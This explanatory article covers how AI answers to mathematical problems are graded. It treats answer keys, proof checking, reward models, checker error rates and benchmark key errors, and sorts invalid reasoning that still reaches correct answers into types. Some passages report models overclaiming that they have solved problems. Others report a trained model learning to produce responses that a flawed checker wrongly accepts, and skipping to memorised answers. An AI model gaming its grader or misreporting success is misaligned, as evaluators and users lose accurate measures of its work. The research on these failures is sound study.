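# Grading mathematical work by AI systems: matching answers and checking proofs

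## What is graded: answers, proofs and the claims made from them

Grading mathematical work by AI systems means deciding whether a system's response to a mathematical problem is correct. Most of these systems are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that write out a solution line by line. They work on problems ranging from school arithmetic to conjectures that mathematicians failed to settle for more than a century. A grader can compare only the final answer with a known one, which is called answer matching, or check whether the reasoning establishes the result. Answer matching can be done unattended by a computer, but it passes solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

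### One problem in two forms

A *final-answer problem* is one whose solution ends in a number, an expression or some other object that a grader can compare with a stored answer. For example, a problem might ask for the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every positive integer n, where the answer is 6.

The same fact also makes a *proof problem*, which states a claim and asks for an argument establishing it, such as "Prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every positive integer n, and that no larger integer does." Because the question states the conclusion, every solution ends with it. The grader has no answer to compare, and the grade depends entirely on the argument.

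A valid proof starts by factoring the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by both 2 and 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor above 1, the product is divisible by 6. The expression equals 6 when n = 2, so no larger integer divides it for every n.

Each of those assertions, together with the reason for it, is a *step*. A *valid proof* is an argument that ends in the claim as stated and in which every step follows from the assumptions, earlier steps or correctly cited results. Logicians have a stricter definition, due to David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives it as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Hardly anyone writes proofs that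 way by hand. "At least one of them is even" skips several formal lines, and a reader accepts it because she could fill them in. Graders have to judge how much skipping to allow, so two careful graders can disagree about the same proof.

Suppose a model solves the final-answer version by computing the expression for n = 2, 3 and 4. It gets 6, 24 and 60, and answers 6 because that is the largest number dividing all three. The answer is right, and the case n = 2 does prove that no larger number can work. But checking three cases doesn't prove that 6 divides the expression for every n, and the same method can give a wrong answer. A solver who started at n = 3 would have got 24, 60 and 120, and would have answered 12. Answer matching still passes the model's solution. Such a solution, which a grading method passes although its reasoning is invalid, is called a *false positive*.

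False positives also occur when somebody reads the argument. If one line of the proof above were changed to "a number divisible by two integers is always divisible by their product", a hurried reader might let it through, because the rule happens to hold for 2 and 3 even though it is false in general (4 and 6 both divide 12, but 24 does not). *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) contains a milder, real example, a proof by Google's model Minerva that (a² + b²)/2 is greater than ((a + b)/2)² whenever a and b differ. Minerva correctly reduces this to (a − b)² > 0, but closes with the remark that the square of a real number is positive, which is false for zero. The step needs a ≠ b, which is given in the problem but missing from the remark. Whether the omission loses a point depends on how strict the marker is.

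The opposite error is a *false negative*, a correct and validly argued solution that a grading method fails. For example, a grading program that compares characters will fail a correct answer written as 3! instead of 6. In the proof version, a solver might correctly use induction, noting that going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1) to the expression, which is a multiple of 6 because n(n + 1) is even. A marker who has only the factoring argument as a *reference solution* (a known correct solution for comparison) may still mark this proof down for looking different.

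### Three claims that a grade can support

People rarely want a grade for its own sake. They use it to back up one of three claims:

1. The answer is right.
2. This argument proves it.
3. The system can reason reliably about problems of this kind.

Establishing that an argument is valid also establishes its conclusion, but a correct answer can come from a faulty argument. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) show a model working out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answers 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". On harder, competition-style problems, the human checkers in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found sound reasoning behind only about half of 117 correct answers. The gap between correct answers and sound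 reasoning may be closing, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that it shrinks for the best and largest models.

The same gap exists in research mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a computer-checked version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the checked version does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. If he is right, the result stands, but the paper's argument is still unchecked.

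One valid proof does not show how often a system produces valid proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts marked eleven models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts per model at each problem and each attempt marked out of seven points. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weaker models earned full marks, an attempt at Problem 1 by xAI's Grok 3. Anyone who saw only that solution would have been right to say that it proves the claim. But Grok 3 averaged 2.0 points on Problem 1, so its other three attempts earned about one point in total. These models are from early 2025 and newer ones do much better, but publishing only a system's best attempt still hides how often it fails. *Pass@k* has the same limitation because it is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is graded correct, so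 a system can have a high pass@k and still fail on most attempts.

Reliability also includes knowing when an attempt has failed. Petrov and colleagues note that human competitors usually know whether they have solved a problem, while the models almost always claimed that they had. Uesato and colleagues warn that the steps a model writes down need not represent its internal computation, so even a flawless proof does not show whether the model worked it out or recalled it. To support the claim about reliability, a grader needs repeated attempts and problems the model has not seen before.

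### What a wrong grade costs

Grades of this sort have three main uses, and a mistake does different damage in each.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare systems. Grading errors make its scores misleading, and they can also distort the ranking because they don't affect every system equally. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on a small set of problems chosen because they were prone to false positives. They found bad reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Someone choosing between two models by their answer scores could therefore underestimate the difference between them.

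In training, the grade serves as a *reward*. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grading error therefore changes the model itself. Mang and colleagues point out that if answer matching rewards a model as much for jumping to a remembered answer as for deriving it, training strengthens the habit of jumping. False negatives also do harm by pushing the model away from methods that work.

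Developers usually tell models to put the final answer in a box, where a program can find it. Petrov and colleagues report that on one olympiad problem, which asked for all positive integers k with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that these are the even numbers but then boxed the number 2 as its answer. They blame training on boxed answers, which is plausible, but they inferred this from the transcripts and did not test it.

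The most serious errors come with the third use, accepting a *new theorem*, because no answer key exists and other mathematicians will build on the result. For example, mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is true. Wrongly accepting a proof of it would make all of those results appear settled, and wrongly rejecting one would leave them conditional. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. It requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The article also reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic claimed a proof on November 20, 2026. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code instead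 of a paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the software he had used certified the proof as correct a day later.

### Four ways to grade

An *answer key* is a stored list of answers, and a program compares each final answer with it. Lewkowycz and colleagues, for example, used an algebra library so that 1/√3 and √3/3 would count as the same answer, and they ignored the quality of the reasoning. An *expert* reads the argument and accepts it, rejects it or awards points, often using a *marking scheme*, which lists what earns and loses points on a particular problem. Experts are scarce, and grading takes a lot of their time. Petrov and colleagues needed four judges with olympiad backgrounds, a trial run and two independent markings of each solution to grade work on six olympiad problems.

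A *model grader* is a language model used to judge whether a written proof is valid, or how many points it earns. It is quick and doesn't need a mathematician, but *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes one that gave credit to well-organised proofs whose central claim was false. A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean, in which people or models write statements and proofs as code, and a small part of it, the *kernel*, checks the proofs. The kernel checks a proof only against the *formal statement*, which is the claim as written in code, so someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim.

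### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Whether to grade the answer or the argument became a research question of its own through training, where a model can be rewarded for its result or for its steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the first thorough comparison in 2022, on grade-school word problems. They compared *outcome-based* feedback, which depends only on the final answer, with *process-based* feedback, which covers each step of the reasoning. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right final answer, how often human annotators found at least one wrong step (the *trace error*).

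A model trained on answers alone got 23.5% of final answers wrong, and one trained to imitate full human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their trace error rates, which measure mistakes in the reasoning, were 19.8% and 11.4%. Someone grading only final answers would therefore have rated the models about equal, even though the first reasoned badly nearly twice as often. The trace figures are uncertain, however, because they depend on whether one annotator or both had to flag a mistake. The first model's rate could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the second's from 4.8% to 18.0%.

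Uesato and colleagues also trained *reward models*, separate models that score solutions, and trained some of them only on whether the final answer was right. Surprisingly, the judgements of these models matched human labels on individual steps (85% agreement) better than they matched the answer labels used in training (77%). The team suspects that recognising a good step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

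A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI returned to the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The reward model trained on these marks estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates together, so a ten-step solution with 95% confidence in every step scores about 0.60. For each test problem, the team generated many solutions and kept the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and the step-trained reward model beat the answer-trained one regardless of how many solutions there were to choose from. Because the two reward models had different training sets, the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, using the large reward model in place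 of human labellers, and step feedback did better again. Lightman and colleagues attributed the near-tie of 2022 to scale, since in their own data a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of answer feedback.

The team graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. The 78.2% therefore shows that feedback on steps helps to find right answers, but it does not measure how many of the chosen solutions were valid from start to finish.

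Paying people to mark 800,000 steps does not scale well, so later work looked for alternatives. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists Math-Shepherd, which labels steps automatically, and PRIME, which derives step rewards from answer labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding only correct final answers took models from poor to near-perfect results within a year on AIME and HMMT, two American contests that mostly test final answers. Models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and often approved invalid proofs when asked to check them.

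As a remedy, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek used a model grader as the source of the reward. Experts scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a *verifier* model learned to reproduce those scores and list the faults it found. Because a verifier could give the right score while inventing the faults, the team trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. They then used the verifier's scores to train a proof-writing model. With a great deal of computation per problem, it earned 118 of 120 points from human experts on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest that requires proofs. In the last two rounds of training, no person labelled any proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. The method depends on that agreement, because the proof-writer can learn to commit any fault that the verifier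 habitually misses.

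## Grading against an answer key

Answer matching takes five steps. The grader asks for the answer in a fixed form, extracts it from the response, normalises it, tests whether it equals the stored answer and records the result. A failure at any step can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, and sometimes the stored answer is itself wrong.

### From response to mark

The usual fixed form is a boxed answer, but FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a stricter format. The prompt, given in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), states the answer's type, often an integer or an algebraic expression. The model submits a short Python function that returns an object of that type within 30 seconds. The answer is separate from the reasoning, so nobody has to search for it.

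When a response is ordinary text, a grading program first has to find the answer in it. A crude program that takes the last number would extract 3 from "so x = 7, which satisfies all 3 conditions". Putting the answer in a box prevents that mistake, but the program will still fail if the model boxes the wrong thing, as QwQ did on the olympiad problem about even numbers.

*Normalising* removes differences in writing that carry no mathematical meaning. *TinyV* (2025) catalogues right answers that rule-based checkers can mark wrong. Its examples include "f(x) = 2 x" against "f(x)=2x", and an interval ending in +∞ against the same interval ending in ∞. The stored answer needs as much care as the model's. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model, found that Math-Verify, a checker from the company Hugging Face, could change the expression when parsing the bare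 stored answer. The model's developers therefore put the stored answer in a box first, as the model does with its own.

The program then tests whether the two answers are equal, usually starting with the method that needs the least computation. A *string* comparison checks for the same characters in the same order. A *numerical* comparison converts both answers to decimals and accepts them if they differ by less than a set tolerance. A *symbolic* comparison uses an algebra library to simplify the difference between the two expressions and accepts them if the result is exactly zero. If none of these finds a match, the program can use a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

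Suppose the stored answer is √2 + 1 and the model answers 1/(√2 − 1). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by √2 + 1 gives (√2 + 1)/(2 − 1), so the two are equal. A string comparison fails here, but both expressions come to 2.41421356…, and a symbolic comparison reduces their difference to zero. Other pairs need other tests:

| Stored answer | Model's answer | What handles it |
|---|---|---|
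| (3, +∞) | (3, ∞) | String comparison, after normalising |
| √2 + 1 | 1/(√2 − 1) | Numerical or symbolic comparison |
| {1, 2, 3} | {3, 1, 2} | Comparison as sets, ignoring order |
| √2 + 1 | 2.414 | Numerical comparison, if the problem allows rounding |
| 90° | 0.5π | A language model, or a hand-written rule for units |

Each of these tests can also accept wrong answers. A checker that ignores order everywhere will treat the point (1, 2) as equal to the point (2, 1). A tolerance of one part in a million around a 12-digit integer answer accepts at least 200,000 wrong integers. The number e^(π√163) is not an integer, but it agrees with 262,537,412,640,768,744 to about 30 significant digits, so ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps only about 16, can't reliably distinguish the two.

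*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the angle example in the last row, along with the pair "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Such pairs are hard to grade by rule because the right verdict depends on the question. If a problem asks for a number of minutes and the answer is 180, then 3 is wrong, even though 3 hours is the same length of time.

Grading against an answer key requires a rule for missing answers. FrontierMath gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong or missing one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on the earlier version of the hardest problems, reports that the connection to Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept failing on 3 of 48 problems. Epoch AI retried each at least ten times and then recorded a zero. With a working connection, the published score of 19% could have been up to six percentage points higher.

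### How often answer checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with human judgement on a sample of 1,000. When a checker passed an answer from a strong open model, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers passed only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset.

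Rule-based checkers tend to produce scores that are too low because they reject some correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that the checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. They attributed this to complex problems that only those models can solve. A benchmark that relies on rules alone may therefore underestimate the strongest models the most.

A language model can recover some of the correct answers that rule-based grading rejects. It only has to compare final answers, which is much easier than judging a proof. Huang and colleagues got the best results from a hybrid in which the language model checks only the answers that the rules reject. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

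Language models used alone can do much worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, cites one that had a false-positive rate (wrong answers accepted) of 33.6% and a false-negative rate (right answers rejected) of 16.2% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. These rates concern only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. Models can also be too strict. In a test with deliberately corrupted answers, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of the wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

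Such errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. The MATH-500 rates imply a checker that passes 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. With that checker, a system that solves 90% of the problems would score about 79% and one that solves 30% would score about 49%, which reduces a 60-point gap to about 30 points.

Language models can accept responses that contain no answer. Huang and colleagues gave their checkers empty characters and garbled text, and every checker that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict was easy to fool. Checkers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool. *Checking the Checkers* reports similar results for single symbols and stock opening phrases. Some models accepted these most of the time and others rarely, and larger models were not reliably harder to fool. A grader can avoid the simplest version of this problem by giving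 zero to any empty or unreadable answer without sending it to the language model.

A weakness like this does more damage in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to compare answers, which made it more accurate on their test set. But when they used it to supply rewards, the model being trained learned to produce responses that the checker wrongly accepted. At its best, the trained model averaged 55.6% on standard benchmarks, against 57.3% for a model trained with the original, less accurate checker. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary responses is therefore a poor predictor of how reliable it will be in training.

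### When the key is wrong

A perfect checker still gives the wrong mark if the stored answer is wrong. The FrontierMath benchmark is the clearest example because its makers took more care than most. Its problems range from undergraduate level to research mathematics (Tier 4). *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

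In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered another fault, in the grading program for one Tier 4 problem. It re-graded the saved answers and credited five OpenAI models that had answered correctly. In another Tier 4 problem the question was wrong, so the saved answers were unusable and Epoch AI had to run the stronger models again on a corrected version. Only two of them solved it. One of the public sample problems also contained a mistake. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, with 281,718,171,540, but its author had meant to ask a question with a different answer.

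In spring 2026, Epoch AI used AI to help review all of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In a notice there dated 11 May, it said that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked the problems thoroughly, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. It had found errors in 42% of the 350 original problems, and it corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

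Epoch AI's pages don't explain the large gap between 1 in 20 and 42%, but a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution without solving the problem independently can easily miss a mistake. One easy precaution is to look for problems where several strong models give the same answer but the key gives a different one. The models may all have made the same mistake, but the public sample problem shows that the problem itself can also be at fault.

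Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. GPT-5.2 scored 17% on the old Tier 4 at its highest effort setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32% on the new one, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Epoch AI reports scores on the private problems, of which there were 48 before the revision and 41 after it, so GPT-5.2 solved 8 problems in the first run and 13 in the second. Removing seven problems could have raised the old score to 20% at most. Corrected problems probably explain most of the rest of the increase, but the newer page doesn't state the effort setting, so the two runs may differ in other ways.

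Faulty problems also limited how high the old scores could go. In Tiers 1 to 3, 128 of the 300 problems needed correction or removal. If a perfect solver lost the point on every one of them, it would have scored about 57%. OpenAI reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on those tiers before the revision. That may have been close to the highest possible score, so it may understate how many problems the model could solve. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports 87.7% for the same model on the corrected problems, which is consistent with this explanation, though the figure comes from a secondary leaderboard.

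### Making answers hard to guess

An answer key is informative only if a solver is unlikely to get the right answer without doing the mathematics. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and problems whose answer is a small whole number are only a little better. Besiroglu and colleagues asked FrontierMath's contributors for "guessproof" problems, with large numbers or complicated mathematical objects as answers, so that a solver who skips the work has less than a 1% chance of being right. Reviewers also checked the problems for shortcuts.

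An author can often strengthen a weak question by asking for an answer that depends on the whole solution. For example, the author can ask for the sum of the first ten numbers with a certain property instead of asking whether any number has it. The solver then needs all ten numbers, and one mistake usually changes the total.

A large answer rules out blind guessing but not shortcuts. The problem about n³ − n has the answer 6, which is small enough to guess. Replacing n³ with n¹³ changes the answer to 2730, which nobody would guess. But a model that can run code only has to compute the expression for n = 2 and n = 3, which gives 8,190 and 1,594,320, and find the largest number that divides both, which is 2730. The model is marked correct without having any reason to think that 2730 divides the expression for every other n.

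So reviewers have to ask what a solver could get from a few small cases, a computer search or a plausible but unproved pattern. It is uncertain how well FrontierMath's problems resist such guessing. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor writes that the answers vary greatly in how easy they are to guess. The same person recalls another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, saying he hadn't fully taken in the requirement that answers be hard to guess.

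None of this helps if the answer leaks, since a model can reproduce a 12-digit number from memory as easily as a single digit. Answers can leak through training data, or during the test if the model can search the web. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's warning that a model with web access may find the original dataset or a page that republishes part of it. Epoch AI still lets models search the web on FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* justifies this by saying that the problems are not public and that looking up mathematical papers is legitimate.

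The developer of a model may also have seen the answer key. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it, and Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors did not know the details of this arrangement. As a safeguard, Epoch AI withholds some solutions from OpenAI. If leaked answers were raising a model's score, the model should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on those whose solutions are withheld.

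Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports such a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions it doesn't. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring, but the withheld part of Tier 4 has only 20 problems, too few to rule out a small leak. The comparison also can't detect a leak that exposed both parts equally.

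Errors in an answer key can help detect a leak. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key was probably exposed to it, unless solvers often make that mistake on their own.

### The case for answer keys

The main advantage of an answer key is that marking each response takes almost no expert time, although writing and reviewing the problems takes a lot. A grader can therefore use many problems and mark repeated attempts at each, which is necessary to support a claim about reliability.

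A rule-based checker also gives the same answer the same mark every time, whoever runs the program and whichever model produced the answer. When somebody finds a mistake in the key or the grading program, they can correct it once and re-mark every saved answer, as Epoch AI did in January 2026. A panel of experts that found a mistake in its marking scheme would have to reread the proofs.

Grading against a key also avoids favouring confident writing, familiar layouts or solutions that resemble the grader's own, whereas language models that judge whole proofs have known biases. That was one reason Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, built ProofRank, a benchmark of proof quality, from 382 final-answer problems. They needed to discard incorrect solutions before comparing proofs on qualities such as brevity and simplicity, and known answers made that cheaper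 and less dependent on a model's judgement. They note that language models can be worse at judging their own solutions, and that the strongest judges cost too much to use at scale.

Petrov and colleagues used one language model to filter solutions in two stages. The model first compared each final answer with the stored one, then checked the reasoning step by step to remove incomplete solutions and answers that were right by luck. To test the filter, they compared its verdicts on 200 randomly chosen solutions with GPT-5.4's judgement of the full proofs and settled the disagreements by hand. The filter was right 93.5% of the time.

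## How invalid reasoning reaches a correct result

Most wrong steps lead to a wrong answer, which an answer key exposes. But sometimes the answer is still correct because two mistakes cancel out, a generally false assumption holds in the problem at hand, or the model has the answer before it starts to reason. A grader who knows how this happens can choose problems on which shortcuts fail and see where to look for errors in a suspicious solution.

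### Six types of false positive

Mang and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers only. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of error types, and four annotators then used and refined it while reading 680 solutions to 170 problems, most of them from competitions. They ended up with six types of false positive:

| Type | Cases | Example |
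|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when the solution happens to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | "Cancelling" the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Seeing that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concluding that it always is |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused lines, with no reason |
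| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, in a problem where the largest triangle happens to be |
| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of x = 5, when the problem asks for the absolute value of x |

These errors vary widely in seriousness. A missing check that x isn't zero can be repaired with one extra line, and a lenient marker might not deduct anything for it, whereas a miracle step has no derivation to repair. Since the mildest type is also the most common here, a count of false positives depends heavily on how strict the annotators are. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used a different list (missing steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts) and allowed annotators to ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer. Those annotators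 would probably have passed many of the 15 irrelevant errors in the table, so the counts from the two studies aren't comparable.

Numerical coincidences can be much harder to spot than the one with 16/64. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each step as a round, so it undid six steps, or two rounds, instead of six rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still right because two rounds return any point to where it was, so undoing any even number of rounds changes nothing. Nothing in the solution shows that the model had noticed this.

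The form of the answer can also make a wrong result match the right one by coincidence. Contests such as AIME often turn a fraction m/n into a whole number by asking for m + n. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solver who finds a probability of 9/20 when the true one is 7/22. In both fractions, the numerator and denominator add up to 29, so the solver gets the mark.

### Three faults in one solution

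A single solution can contain several of these faults. One problem in the study asks for all pairs (f, g) of functions from the positive integers to the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation for every n. Its left side is

f^(g(n)+1)(n) + g^(f(n))(n)

and its right side is

f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1.

An exponent on a function means repeated application, so f²(n) is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n with g(n) = 1.

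The model starts by guessing. It tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, which gives 2 = 1 at n = 1, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, which gives 4 = 2. Next it writes that it will take a different approach and proposes f(n) = n with g(n) = 1 without giving a reason, which is the miracle step. Both sides of the equation equal 2 at n = 1, and the model overgeneralises from that one value when it presents the pair as a solution.

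Finally, the model tries to show that no other pair works. It sets g(n) = 1, which reduces the equation to f²(n) + 1 = f(n+1), and then sets f(n) = n. Applying f twice to n gives n, so both sides should equal n + 1. But the model reads f²(n) as n squared and gets n² + 1 = n + 1. Because this isn't true for all n, it concludes that its own pair is the only solution.

Mang and colleagues class this last mistake as an irrelevant error because it doesn't change the answer. That seems lenient. The model's answer is the pair it has just tested, so the line would prove the answer wrong if it were correct. Correcting the line still wouldn't rule out any other pair.

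Little of what the model wrote would belong in a valid solution. Checking that the pair works takes one line, since both sides of the equation equal n + 1. To rule out other pairs, a solver first has to prove that f(n) = n, which is the hard part. The equation then reduces to gⁿ(n) + g(n+1) = 2, and because both terms are positive integers, each must be 1. The model's solution includes no attempt to prove that f(n) = n, but answer matching gives it full marks.

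### One assumption, two problems

Whether an unproved assumption leads to a wrong answer depends on the problem. Take x, y and z that are at least 0 and add up to 1, and ask for the largest possible value of

- xy + yz + zx
- x²y + y²z + z²x

A solver might assume in both cases that the maximum occurs when the three variables are equal, because they seem to play the same role in each expression. Setting x = y = z = 1/3 gives 1/3 for the first expression, which is the true maximum. It gives 1/9 for the second, but the true maximum is 4/27, at x = 2/3, y = 1/3 and z = 0. Answer matching therefore passes the first solution and fails the second, although the reasoning is identical.

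A valid solution to the first problem starts from 1 = (x + y + z)² = x² + y² + z² + 2(xy + yz + zx). The sum of the squares is at least xy + yz + zx, because twice the difference is (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)². So 1 is at least 3(xy + yz + zx), and xy + yz + zx is at most 1/3.

The second problem takes a little more work. Replacing x with y, y with z and z with x leaves the expression unchanged, so a solver can rename the variables in such a way that y lies between x and z. Then

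y(x + z)² − (x²y + y²z + z²x) = z[xy + (x − y)(y − z)],

and the right-hand side can't be negative, because x − y and y − z never have opposite signs. The expression is therefore at most y(x + z)² = y(1 − y)², whose largest value for y between 0 and 1 is 4/27, at y = 1/3.

The first expression, unlike the second, stays the same when any two variables swap places, but this symmetry doesn't justify the assumption. x² + y² + z² has the same symmetry, and setting the variables equal gives its *smallest* value, 1/3. Its largest value is 1, when one variable is 1 and the others are 0.

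Pairs like this help a grader who has only an answer key. If a system answers 1/3 and 1/9, it has almost certainly assumed that the variables are equal. If it answers 1/3 and 4/27, it has avoided that mistake, but it may have found both values by a numerical search and proved neither.

### Where miracle steps come from

Unlike most other types of false positive, a miracle step doesn't show the reader how the solver got the answer, so Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answer without any reasoning. They made it output only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other types of false positive.

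AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model does better than that, so it has some information about the answer before it writes any reasoning, though having the right answer among 64 candidates is much weaker than knowing it.

Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a significant part of the explanation. The model's training data may have included the problem and its answer, and when the derivation fails, the model skips to the memorised answer. They consider three rival explanations and find each insufficient, though their arguments vary in strength.

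The first alternative explanation is that some problems are easy enough for the model to solve without written reasoning. The team considers this unlikely because the model solves less than 20% of the competition problems on its first attempt, even when it writes out its reasoning. But every false positive comes from a problem that the model answered correctly at least once, and those problems are likely to be easier than average.

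Easily guessed answers are an unlikely explanation for correct results from invalid reasoning on benchmarks whose answers include three-digit integers, algebraic expressions and functions.

The third explanation is that the model uses cues in the question to narrow down the answer. Mang and colleagues argue that recall would then be much lower on OlympiadBench, whose answers are more varied than AIME's. They call the rates on the different benchmarks comparable, but 33% to 73% is a wide range. Their examples also fit this explanation fairly well. For an AIME problem with the answer 468, they print 13 of the model's candidates, including 312, 208, 325 and 1,040. Twelve of the 13 are multiples of 13, and the problem is about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. The model seems to have multiplied the radius by other plausible numbers. In 64 tries, that will sometimes produce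 the right answer without any memory of it.

A better test would use problems written after the model's training data was collected. The model could not have memorised the answers to these problems, but it could still build answers from numbers in the question. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation. The probe may also have covered only the 21 miracle steps in the table, in which case chance could account for much of the gap between 83% and 63%.

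There is also direct evidence that a model's answer can be fixed early without having been memorised. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how likely its eventual answer already was. On 18 of 40 kinds of puzzle, cutting the reasoning barely changed that likelihood, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model began to write. A program generates these puzzles, which makes memorised answers unlikely. On puzzles where the reasoning was both unimportant and too vague to check, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, which suggests that written reasoning wasn't needed.

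The cause matters when choosing a remedy. New problems prevent a model from recalling answers, but they don't prevent it from guessing well.

### When the problem supplies the conclusion

A proof problem states the result, so a model doesn't need to recall or guess it. The model can write an argument that ends at that result and skips any steps it can't prove.

The simplest way is to assume the conclusion. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) defines this fault, circular reasoning, as using the desired conclusion or an equivalent statement as a premise, openly or not. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reports both circular reasoning and proof by example (also called overgeneralisation) in olympiad solutions by models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

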